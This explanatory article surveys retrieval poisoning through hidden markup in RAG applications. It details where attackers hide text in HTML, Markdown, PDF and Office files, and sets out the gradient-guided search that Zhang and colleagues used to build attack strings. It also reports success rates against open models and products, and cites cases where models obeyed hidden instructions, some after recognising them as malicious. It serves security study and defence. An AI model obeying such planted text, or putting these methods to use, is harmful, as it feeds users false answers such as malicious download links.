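# Retrieval poisoning through hidden markup: text that people cannot see and language models read

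## How can a model read text that a person looking at the same page cannot see?

Retrieval poisoning through hidden markup is an attack on applications that use a large language model to answer questions from documents. The attacker publishes a document that looks ordinary but contains text that a browser or viewer never displays. The application's software extracts this text with the rest of the file and passes it to the model, which then gives a wrong answer. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Go and colleagues, 2024) described the attack and named it retrieval poisoning, but *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) uses that name for tampering with which documents a system retrieves.

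Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with ColossalAI, a system for training large neural networks on many processors at once. A user asks an application how to install it and supplies a page of installation instructions as a reference. The page shows the correct download link, but the application answers with the attacker's link, which leads to a malicious program. Checking the page beforehand would not have helped the user, because the attacker left the visible text unchanged.

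### One document's path to the model

The application in this example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so the model can answer from material outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues studied RAG applications that developers build with LangChain, a popular framework of ready-made components.

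A developer or a user first downloads the ColossalAI page, including its hidden text. A document parser (also called a loader) then turns the file into plain text. The parser discards the formatting, so nothing in the plain text shows that part of it was invisible on the page.

Next, a text splitter cuts the plain text into passages called chunks. Some splitters cut at section boundaries, while others cut at a fixed length and let neighbouring chunks overlap slightly. The attacker places the hidden string close to the download link so that the string is more likely to stay whole and end up in the same chunk as the link. *Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning in realistic RAG systems, showed that a chunk boundary can cut planted text in two, and that existing attacks remained effective only when the text did not need splitting, as with short documents.

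The application then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in a database. All of this can happen long before anyone asks a question.

When the user asks how to install ColossalAI, the application searches the database for the closest chunks. It retrieves the poisoned chunk because that chunk is about installing ColossalAI. The application then puts the chunk and the question into a prompt template, a standard wording for such requests. Zhang and colleagues call the result the augmented request. The model receives it as one continuous text and generates an answer. In that text, the true link and the attacker's string appear side by side, and nothing marks the attacker's string as invisible on the original page.

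### Why the parser and the browser disagree

An HTML file mixes text with markup. A browser applies the styling rules, which set colours, sizes and positions and can hide an element altogether, and then draws the page. A person sees only this rendered text. Many parsers just collect the text and drop the markup, without working out where a sentence would appear on the screen or whether it would appear at all. A paragraph that the styling hides is still in the file, so it appears in the extracted text.

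Determining which text is visible takes much more work than extracting it. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of instructions that people had planted on live web pages, researchers loaded pages in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for the content to finish rendering, and located the planted text. They then checked the surrounding element's size, its contrast with the background, whether something clipped it, and whether another element covered it. A parser that only collects text makes none of these checks.

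A PDF can display one word and give a text extractor another, even with no hidden text in the file. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that PDF viewers and text extractors handle the same character codes differently. The viewer draws the shape that the font assigns to a code, while the extractor looks up a letter for that code in a mapping table. The table gives search, copying and accessibility tools usable text even when a font has an unusual encoding, but the PDF standard does not require its letters to match the shapes on the page.

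An application could avoid most of the problem by having a vision model read an image of every page, as a person would. The main obstacle is cost, which Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, puts at roughly a hundred times that of text extraction. Extracted text is also easier to split and index. Some services seem to use both methods. Liu and Ming found one commercial chat website where hidden text had no effect in short PDFs but did in longer ones, apparently because the site switched from page images to text extraction.

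Extraction can also destroy evidence that text was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that flattening a PDF into plain text may remove the coordinates, the font details and the instructions for painting each piece of text. A filter that runs after this step has only the words, so it cannot detect that a sentence sat outside the edge of the page.

### Where the text can hide

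The simplest and most common way to hide text in HTML is to give it the same colour as its background, according to *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts. An attacker can also set an element not to display, make it transparent, shrink it to almost nothing, move it off the screen or cover it with an image. All of these methods leave the text in the file and change only how a browser displays it, so a parser that ignores styling still picks it up.

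Text can also be hidden in the markup itself. A comment is a note for whoever edits the file. Alt text describes an image for people who cannot see it, and ARIA labels similarly describe buttons and other page elements. Whether such text reaches a model depends on the parser.

Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, tested several of these places at once. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, five of them invisible, and asked the agents about the bins (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026).

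| Where the instruction was | Could a person see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Block with its display switched off | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Alt text of an image | No | No |
| One-pixel element, also hidden from screen readers | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The extractor kept whatever the file stored as page text and dropped the comment and the alt text. One of the planted instructions was to report that the £52 subscription was free. The agents gave the correct price on all three routes that Saxton tried. They listed the four instructions that reached them as untrusted text and followed none of them. Because one person tested one system with one page, the result doesn't show how often such attacks fail, but it does show that hidden text can reach a model without changing its answer.

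The table does not hold for every parser either. Guo and Wei built a test collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, and there alt text did reach the models. The prompt told the models not to follow any instructions in the retrieved material. Without defences at the parsing stage, they still followed an instruction in alt text on 27.8% of queries, compared with 34.0% for hidden stretches of page text, 30.1% for off-screen text, 23.2% for zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and 9.6% for ARIA labels. The models were open-weight ones from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, much less capable than those of late 2026, so the differences between hiding places are probably more informative than the absolute rates.

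A less obvious place to hide text is in Markdown, a simple format that many software projects use for their documentation. The line that opens a block of code can name a programming language, so that the viewer colours the code correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that extra text on that line doesn't appear on the rendered page or disturb the colouring, but the parser still reads it. They hid text there in the ColossalAI attack. This method suits installation guides particularly well because the commands that users copy are in code blocks.

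A PDF can contain text that is off the edge of the page, in white, in a tiny font, or in a rendering mode that leaves it invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian used all four methods to build their test files. Liu and Ming catalogued 25 methods of making a PDF's extracted text differ from the visible page, including the mismatched mapping tables. Each method worked on at least one of the 16 PDF processing tools and pipelines they tested.

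Office files can also contain hidden text. Li examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 kinds of location in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where the normal view does not show text but at least one extractor reads it, such as hidden slides, hidden spreadsheet rows and speaker notes. Most hidden text is innocent. It appeared in 7% of a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, so its presence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

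### What the attacker needs, and why people miss it

The attacker in the original study controls only a published document and has to wait for somebody to use it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the framework, which is easy to learn because the code for LangChain's parsers, splitters and standard templates is public. They also assume access to the target model's weights, because they find the hidden string by optimisation, using the model's gradients. The attacker does not control the application or the user's question, though the question is fairly easy to guess when the document is an installation guide.

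Access to the weights is the most demanding of these assumptions, and later studies do not make it. The attacker in Guo and Wei's benchmark knows which hiding places tend to survive parsing, but not the weights or the system's prompts. Li and Liu and Ming likewise give the attacker control of only the file. These studies don't need the weights because they mostly hide readable statements, and a false sentence in plain English does not have to be tuned to a particular model.

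A user is unlikely to notice the poisoning. Their question is harmless, so a filter on user messages would not flag it, and the false answer looks like a correct one. Carefully reviewing the rendered page doesn't help either, because it shows only the true text. A reviewer would have to open the source file or ask for the extracted text, and few people do either with an installation guide.

A reader could detect the deception by comparing the answer with the rendered page, because the two show different links. Li says the attack need not fool a reader who makes that comparison. But many people use these applications to avoid reading the page. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. This is routine with a shared retrieval database, where a document that a colleague approves once can keep affecting answers for users who have never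 opened it.

### Tests of newer parsers and services

A year after the original paper, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested the parsing step alone and on a much larger scale. They applied 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files, ran the files through five popular data loaders, and report a 74.4% success rate across 357 scenarios. Some techniques add hidden text, and others distort existing text. For instance, PhantomText, the toolkit the team released, can swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, so that a person reads a normal word but the software receives a different string of characters.

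The 74.4% is the share of attacks that got through the loader, not a rate of wrong answers. hemlock's *Research Foundation*, the documentation of a security-testing tool that builds on the paper, separates the team's work into two experiments. The first, which produced this figure, did not require a language model to answer anything. An attack succeeded if the planted text appeared in the loader's output or the distorted text stayed distorted.

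According to hemlock, LangChain, the framework from the 2024 study, was the most vulnerable of the five loaders. Attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time with added text and 85% with distorted text. LlamaIndex was the least vulnerable, at 67% and 63%. Word files were the easiest format to poison (89% for added text) and PDFs the hardest, with HTML in between. Text in a file's metadata mostly failed to get through, except with LangChain.

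The second experiment did measure final output. Castagnaro and colleagues attacked six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. hemlock reports that transparent text, zero-size text and text outside the page succeeded every time on all six, and that metadata never did. The models behind these systems, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, are now old.

The best evidence for current products comes from Li, who tested four chat assistants and four coding agents as deployed in October 2026. One test file was a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text. An attack counted only if the system repeated the false claim without a warning, so the test measured changed answers. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex repeated the claim without a warning in all ten trials, Claude Code did so twice, and ChatGPT and Google's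 Antigravity never did. Li uploaded the files directly, which made the attack easier than in the ColossalAI case because the hidden text did not have to be retrieved first. The hidden sentence was worded as an ordinary statement of fact, so after extraction it looked like any other line of the report. The files contained no commands of the kind that Saxton's agents had recognised and refused.

Claude had ten failures and Claude Code had two, which suggests that the outcome depends on more than the model. Liu and Ming reached a similar conclusion when they compared models of the same name through official programming interfaces, cloud providers, chat websites and local software. Each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 PDF techniques, and the software that prepared the document mattered more than the model that read it.

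## How did Zhang et al. build the attack, and how often did it work?

Zhang and colleagues first studied LangChain to learn where they could put a hidden string and what prompt it would end up in. They then searched for a short string that would make a particular model give a chosen wrong answer to that prompt.

### What an attacker can learn from LangChain

Developers reuse LangChain's components, so one analysis of LangChain applies to many applications. The project had more than 72,000 GitHub stars when Zhang et al. wrote their paper. They found that an attacker can exploit LangChain's document parsers, text splitters and prompt templates.

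The parser determines where the attacker can hide text, such as in the opening line of a Markdown code block. The splitter determines how close the string must be to the key fact. If the splitter cuts at section boundaries, the string only has to be in the same section as the fact. If it cuts at a fixed length, such as a set number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the distance between the string and the fact matters, although overlap between chunks helps the attacker.

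Suppose each chunk is 500 tokens long and shares 50 tokens with the next. If the passage made up of the string, the fact and the text between them is at most 50 tokens long, at least one chunk always contains all of it. If the passage is 100 tokens long, about one placement in nine leaves no chunk with the whole passage. In general this share is (s − o) / (L − o), for a passage of s tokens, chunks of L tokens and an overlap of o tokens, where o is smaller than both s and L. These numbers are only illustrative, since Zhang et al. recommend an "appropriate distance" without giving one.

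The attacker needs the template because the search tunes the string to a complete prompt, including the text before and after the string. Developers use or adapt LangChain's standard templates, so the attacker can fill one in with the chunk and a likely question to get a good approximation of the augmented request.

### The search for an attack sequence

The attacker first writes a target answer. This is usually the model's own correct answer with only the essential information changed, such as the download link. The search then repeats five steps:

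1. Insert the current string into the augmented request and let the model generate an answer.
2. Compare this answer with the target. If the essential information matches, stop. The rest of the wording may differ.
3. If it does not match, calculate the loss, a number that is lower the closer the model is to producing the target. Also calculate the gradient, which indicates how changes to the string would affect the loss.
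4. Make 32 new strings. For each one, pick a token of the current string at random and replace it, using the gradient as a guide.
5. Calculate the loss for the new strings, keep one with a lower loss, and go back to the start.

The search fails if it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If it succeeds, the attacker hides the string in the original document.

The loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × cross-entropy over the whole target answer + w × cross-entropy over its crucial tokens

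Cross-entropy measures how unlikely a text is under the model. It is usually the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. It is zero if the model is certain to produce the text.

The crucial tokens need extra weight because the rest of the target answer is mostly the model's own wording, which is already likely. A string can therefore have a low loss over the whole answer even when the model is still more likely to output the true link than the false one. If the false link takes up 10 of the answer's 136 tokens, those tokens carry about 7% of the weight in a plain average. With w at 0.5, they carry 54%, and the search favours changes that make the false link more likely over changes that affect only the surrounding sentences. Zhang and colleagues do not report their value of w, the starting string or the maximum number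 of rounds.

The procedure closely resembles Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method best known for finding strings that make a model answer forbidden requests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to attack AI agents, and their results help to judge the 2024 experiments.

### Tests on three open models

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 documents, including software installation instructions and medication guides. They attacked Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, where "7b" means 7 billion parameters. They ran each model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random.

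| Model | Successful attacks at 0.7 | Successful attacks at 1.0 | Strings from 1.0 that still worked with another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 16 of 27 (59.26%) |
| Llama2-13b | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 13 of 28 (46.43%) |
| Mistral-7b | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 16 of 25 (64.00%) |

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 88.33%, or 159 of 180 attempts. (The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.) An attack took about 136 rounds on average and scored 32 new strings in each, or more than 4,000 in total. The final string had about 30 tokens, a twentieth of the 595 in an average augmented request.

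In these tests the team put the string directly into the augmented request, without using a parser, a splitter or a database search. The 88.33% success rate therefore measures how often the search for a working string succeeds when the attacker knows the exact prompt.

The reported success rate may also include some luck. A model's answers vary from run to run at these temperatures, and the published search stops at the first answer that contains the false information, so a string that works only occasionally could count as a success. However, Zhang et al. also tested the strings found at temperature 0.7 on models running at 1.0 and report an attack success rate of 86.67%, which suggests that few of the successes were flukes. Hofer and colleagues addressed this more systematically by running each finished string six times.

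The differences between the models are too small to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama2-13b was the easiest to attack because the strings sometimes make smaller models give answers unrelated to the question. But at each temperature, the attack succeeded on only one more document with Llama2-13b than with Llama2-7b. They also describe Mistral-7b as more robust, although at temperature 0.7 the attack succeeded the same number of times on it as on Llama2-7b and needed only one more round on average.

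A real attacker will often have the template slightly wrong, so the team tested the strings from temperature 1.0 with a very different template. The original described the situation, gave the retrieved content and then asked the question. The new one asked the question first and had no description. The team reports that 56.56% of the strings still worked. This is the average of the three rates in the table, which leave out the documents for which the search had already failed. By the counts in the table, 45 strings still worked, which is half of the 90 combinations of a document and a model. The paper does not give this overall rate; it is calculated from the published percentages.

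A success rate of one half is still useful to an attacker, who could probably raise it by tuning one string to several templates at once. Hofer and colleagues did something similar, tuning each string to 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, these general strings succeeded 24.1% of the time, about as often as strings tuned to one combination (23.0%). The main drawback was that a run took about 22 hours on a high-end graphics processor instead of 1.5.

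The team did not test different user questions, because it found their effect hard to measure objectively. This gap is significant because users can ask how to install a program in many ways. *Confundo* tested four other poisoning attacks with reworded questions, and their success fell by a further 40–50%. Rewording might harm Zhang and colleagues' attack less. The other attacks plant text that must match the question well enough to be retrieved, whereas an application would probably retrieve a genuine installation page however the user phrased the request. But the string might still lose its effect on the model, because the search tuned it to one question.

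### Tests on a real application

Zhang and colleagues also attacked ChatChat, a popular application built with LangChain. In this test, ChatChat used Mistral-7b as its model, and the poisoned documents went through the whole process of parsing, splitting and retrieval. The team managed to hide a string in all 30 documents.

| Format | Documents | String reached the model | Answer changed | 95% interval for changed answers |
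|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 14 | 12 | 10 | 45–88% |
| Markdown | 10 | 9 | 6 | 31–83% |
| HTML | 6 | 5 | 4 | 30–90% |
| All | 30 | 26 | 20 | 49–81% |

The attack changed the answer for 20 of the 30 documents, an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.67%. Of the 26 strings that reached the model, 20 had the intended effect (77%).

The other four strings never reached the model because they disrupted retrieval. A hidden string becomes part of its chunk, so it changes the vector that the application uses to find that chunk. Thirty tokens of near-gibberish can make a passage about installing ColossalAI look less relevant to a question about installing it. The search for attack strings doesn't prevent this because its loss depends only on the model's answer.

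Six strings reached the model but did not produce the false answer. The team suggests that ChatChat may have decoded unusual characters in them incorrectly. Another possible cause is that a string can split into different tokens when software converts it to text and the model reads it again. Hofer and colleagues rejected any candidate that changed in this way and allowed only printable ASCII characters.

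ChatChat's own prompt template could also have weakened some strings. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they tuned the strings to that template. If they did not, 20 of 26 is a better result than the 16 of 25 that still worked when the template changed on the same model.

The evidence is thin for the team's claim that PDFs had a higher success rate because injection was easier. Strings from Markdown files reached the model slightly more often than strings from PDFs, and the samples are too small to rank the formats. The last column of the table shows 95% Wilson intervals, calculated here from the published counts. These are a standard estimate of the range of underlying rates compatible with a small sample, and the three ranges overlap almost completely. They account only for chance, not for the choice of documents. The team deliberately collected more PDFs because they are well structured,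 while web pages often include menus and other clutter that make the application work less well.

The paper was preliminary, and the conference profile of Binqi Zeng, one of its authors, lists it in the "Ideas, Visions and Reflections" track of a 2024 software engineering conference. Later that year, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) presented a fuller evaluation of what they now called content poisoning in *Imperceptible Content Poisoning in LLM-Powered Applications*. The attack had an average success rate of 89.60% on five models and worked on 72.00% of the content they tried in four popular applications. The additional applications are the most valuable part of this evaluation, because ChatChat alone might have been unusually easy to attack. The evaluation is not an independent replication, since most of the same researchers carried out both studies, but they published a guide to reproducing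 the results as an artifact of the second paper, so others can check them.

### Would the strings work on closed models?

The search needs the model's weights, so an attacker can run it against an application that uses Llama or Mistral, but not directly against one that uses a closed model such as GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues left closed models to future work and proposed attacking them by transfer, which means finding a string on an open model and using it on a closed one.

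Hofer and colleagues tested transfer in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which AI agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. Each planted text was a plain instruction with 15 tuned tokens before it and 15 after, so the tuned part was about as long as Zhang and colleagues' strings.

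The researchers selected texts that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Texts tuned to a single task had an average success rate of 61.3% on that model, 22% to 25% on three larger Qwen models, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Texts tuned to many tasks did no better on those last three models, but succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 88.33%, because making an agent take a specific action is harder than changing a link in an answer. But the sharp drop outside the Qwen family suggests that a string tuned to Llama 2 would rarely work on a closed model. The original results are weak evidence even about current open models, because Llama 2 and Mistral-7b date from 2023 and are far less capable than those models.

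It is also unclear how much the gradients helped. In two of AgentDojo's four settings, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided changes with random ones and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient-guided version about 25%. An attacker may therefore not need the model's gradients, but would still need some access to the model to score the candidates. Zhang and colleagues did not try random changes.

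### Was the search necessary?

A more important omission is that Zhang and colleagues never hid an ordinary sentence for comparison, such as a statement that the false link is the correct one or an instruction to give that link. Their results show that an optimised string can change an answer, but not that optimisation was necessary. The search could build pieces of the false link into the string, which might then work much like a plain false statement.

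Hofer and colleagues also tested a plain instruction. It succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack setting and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. Optimisation improved on this overall. The best method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), did not need access to the target model's weights. In TAP, one language model writes readable instructions and revises them according to how the target responds. With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, roughly twice as often as the gradient-based search. Against GPT-5, it succeeded only about 5% of the time.

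Plain false statements seem to be more effective than this when the aim is just to change an answer. *Confundo* used a small language model to write short, readable false statements, averaging about 31 words. They produced the attacker's answer to 86–92% of questions on a range of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack needed no access to the target system. The method does involve optimisation, because the researchers had to train the writing model to make its statements effective. But they trained it using small stand-in models, and the statements also worked on models from other families.

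Li misled several assistants in 2026 with a compliance report that contained no optimised strings either. It used only plain false statements, namely the security certification and a vendor approval in the alternative text of a drawing.

Llama 2 and Mistral-7b might well have repeated a plain false link too. If so, the attacker could have skipped the search, and the attack would have taken less work and been more widely usable than the 2024 experiments suggest.

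## Is this indirect prompt injection or a different attack?

Retrieval poisoning counts as indirect prompt injection if the term covers any outside content that steers a model, but not if the content must include an instruction that the model obeys, because the hidden string contains no readable instruction. Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack is different, but only one of their reasons is very convincing.

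### What indirect prompt injection originally meant

Prompt injection at first meant typing text into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions, so the attacker and the user were the same person. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a version in which they are different people, and called it indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants a prompt in content that someone else's application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. The application adds this content to the model's input, and the model may then act on the planted prompt as if it came from the user. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one text, with no reliable boundary between them.

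Greshake and colleagues also hid their prompts, placing them in HTML comments on their own test pages. Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could read the user's open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and it followed the hidden instructions. Some made it summarise search results wrongly, and others made it add a malicious link to an answer as suggested further reading, which is close to what happens in the ColossalAI example. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a prompt meant to remove its restrictions, but it accepted such prompts from a web page. The paper gives examples without success rates, so it shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

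### The case for a difference

Zhang and colleagues write that prompt injection typically assumes a malicious user, whereas the user in their scenario is innocent. That assumption holds only for direct prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection is defined by an innocent user, and their next sentence cites Greshake's team for injecting long malicious instructions through external content.

They also contrast the length of those instructions with that of their own strings, which average about 30 tokens, but an instruction can be just as short. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) used a hidden ten-word instruction to make a model summarise a page in the voice of a pirate. Length also matters little when people cannot see the text.

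They also say that their attack is harder to notice because they studied the framework to find good hiding places. This is a real contribution, since Greshake's team relied on HTML comments, which some parsers discard, while the opening line of a Markdown code block survived the parser in the 2024 study. However, an attacker could put an ordinary instruction in the same line, so the better hiding place improves delivery without making this a different kind of attack.

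The strongest argument is that the strings can get past filters that look for instructions. This is plausible, because near-gibberish contains little that such a filter would recognise. The short paper supports the claim with two citations and no experiment, though Zhang and colleagues' longer paper, from October 2024, reports that existing defences were ineffective against the attack. But some filters measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and these can flag gibberish. In one example from *Confundo*, a poison text made with a gradient-based method had a perplexity of 94.8, compared with 23.4 for the Harry Potter dataset that it was meant to blend into.

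### Broad and strict definitions

Definitions of prompt injection have widened since 2023. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, at first tied the term closely to users who trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. By 2025, according to the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media, it distinguished direct from indirect injection and included examples involving RAG. OWASP now defines prompt injection as a prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes a hidden string that replaces a download link.

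*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to follow instructions embedded in untrusted content. It is less clear how an optimised string fits this definition. One could call it an instruction in a form that only the model responds to, or a false statement if it contains pieces of the false link. Zhang's team did not investigate which description fits.

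The distinction matters in practice because a model that perfectly obeys a developer's rule to ignore instructions in retrieved documents can still repeat a false statement from one of them. The model cannot ignore the statements too, because the purpose of RAG is to have it rely on them.

### Hiding, wording and retrieval are separate choices

An attacker makes three choices that the names of these attacks do not separate: whether to hide the text, what kind of text to plant, and whether to design it so that the application retrieves it. Zhang's team hid an optimised string and relied on the genuine page around it for retrieval. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, instead planted readable false statements without hiding them and wrote them to be retrieved.

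Each of their texts has two parts. GPT-4 writes the first, a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checks that a model reading only this passage gives the chosen wrong answer. The attacker adds a second part that makes the text resemble the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the application's search system can use the question itself, while one who has the search model's parameters can optimise this part. With five such texts per question in a database of millions, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 90%.

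Zou and colleagues compared this method with several others on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a database of 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. The application retrieved five passages for each question, and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that the attacker had planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
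| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| String optimised to change the answer | 0% | 2% |
| False statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
| Question followed by a false statement | 96% | 97% |

A text can be retrieved every time and still have almost no effect on the answer. The string optimised to change the answer, which came from an adaptation of GCG, failed because the search system never retrieved it. Zhang's attack avoids this problem because its string is in the same chunk as genuine installation instructions.

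The results do not show whether an instruction or a false statement works better. The instruction succeeded less often here but more often on a set of web search questions (71% against 57%), and both succeeded more than 90% of the time on a third set. The 97% was measured under conditions that favoured the attack. The planted texts took up nearly all of the five retrieved passages, so little in PaLM 2's input contradicted them. In the ColossalAI case, by contrast, the true link is beside the hidden string.

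*Confundo* plants only one text per question. It trains the model that writes these texts to make them easy to retrieve and to keep at least one part effective after a text splitter divides them. For the second goal, it cuts each text in two at a random point during training and scores the more effective piece.

They also propose hiding such texts on a website to protect it from companies that copy its content without permission. To test this, they made an academic homepage for an invented person and added false statements that the page's styling kept off the screen. A RAG system built from a copy of the page correctly answered 40 questions about the person before the change, but only two afterwards. Visitors would see no difference, but if one asked an AI assistant about the page, and the assistant extracted text in the same way, it would probably get the answers wrong too.

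| Attack | Hidden from people? | Kind of text | Designed to be retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Yes, in the Bing Chat tests | Instruction | No, though an attacker could promote the page in search results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Optimised string | No, the genuine page is already relevant |
| Zou and colleagues | No | False statement | Yes |
| *Confundo* | Only when used to protect a website | False statement | Yes |

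"Retrieval poisoning" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the 2024 attack, which changes the answer but not which documents are retrieved. Guo and Wei use the term to mean tampering with retrieval itself, a meaning that fits *PoisonedRAG* better.

### Hidden instructions on real websites

People already put hidden instructions on live websites, mostly for purposes other than deceiving a reader. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, researchers took 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. After excluding harmless matches, such as articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found 3,312 more through Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

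More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular phrase. Only about 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one purpose. Of the most common wordings, the one closest to the ColossalAI attack told the AI to send the user to a different website. It appeared 1,262 times, all on one site.

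About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays. More than half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Others were in comments, metadata and data intended for search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers used a browser to check whether these were visible in January 2026, many had disappeared from their pages. Of the 2,939 they could still check, 92% were hidden, most often by colours that blended into the background.

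The 92% may be slightly too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines. Text just below that threshold is harder to read but still visible.

None of this measures how common Zhang's attack is. A keyword search finds only injections that contain a familiar phrase, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. It misses optimised strings and plain false statements about a download link, because neither contains such a phrase.

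### How often models obey

The same researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page and gave it the content in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
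| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that plain text lacks the warning signs present in HTML. HTML markup shows when a sentence is inside a comment or an element hidden by styling, and either is a reason to doubt that the sentence belongs to the page. LangChain's parsers remove these cues, so the plain-text result is the most relevant one for the applications that Zhang's team studied.

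Errors account for part of the difference. HTML and full server responses are long, and some models failed because the input did not fit, which left fewer trials in which they could have followed the hidden instructions. Errors cannot explain the result for snapshots, where they were rare. But a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text, so the model may not have received the instructions in those trials.

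The plain-text rate probably understates the effect of an instruction that does reach a model. The researchers drew their 100 instructions from the whole collection, in which headers were the most common location, and plain text extracted from a page omits headers. The instructions were also crude. Most of those in the collection were fixed phrases that a website's owner had aimed at any bot that visited, whereas an attacker targeting a particular application could test and refine the wording.

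Smaller models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed injected instructions in five of 800 trials (0.6%). The published rates imply that all five were among the 200 plain-text trials, for a plain-text rate of 2.5%. These two models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six trials across the study, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

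Verma and Yadav found much higher rates with weaker models. They hid one instruction in each of 140 test pages and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B IT on 22 (16%). Both models received the full HTML as well as the visible text, so they could have used the markup to recognize that the instruction was hidden, but they often followed it anyway. The rates may be higher partly because an instruction to write like a pirate is compatible with writing a summary, while a demand for random numbers is not.

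The hiding place also mattered. Of Llama 4 Scout's 41 failures, 31 came from metadata, comments and scripts, which many text extractors drop. The other ten came from transparent text, which an extractor that ignores styling would keep.

A model's low rate of obeying hidden instructions is weak evidence of how it handles a hidden false statement, such as the security certification that misled most of the products in Li's tests.

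## Which mitigations have been proposed, and how well do they work?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues suggested showing users the source of an answer and having one model rewrite retrieved content before another uses it, but they tested neither defence. Later researchers have mostly tried to keep hidden text out of the model's input, either by removing it from the document or by giving the model only what a person would see.

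### Showing the source or rewriting it

If an application shows the passages behind an answer, the user can compare the answer with them. Zhang and colleagues themselves object that this takes a lot of time when the material is complex.

Which version of the source the user sees also matters. The extracted text would expose an optimised string, because 30 tokens of near-gibberish next to a download link look odd. But a hidden false sentence in plain language would look like any other sentence in the extracted text and seem to confirm the wrong answer. The rendered page shows neither, so it helps only a user who compares its link with the one in the answer. Highlighting the cited passage on the rendered page may be the best option, since the application could not highlight a passage that the page does not display.

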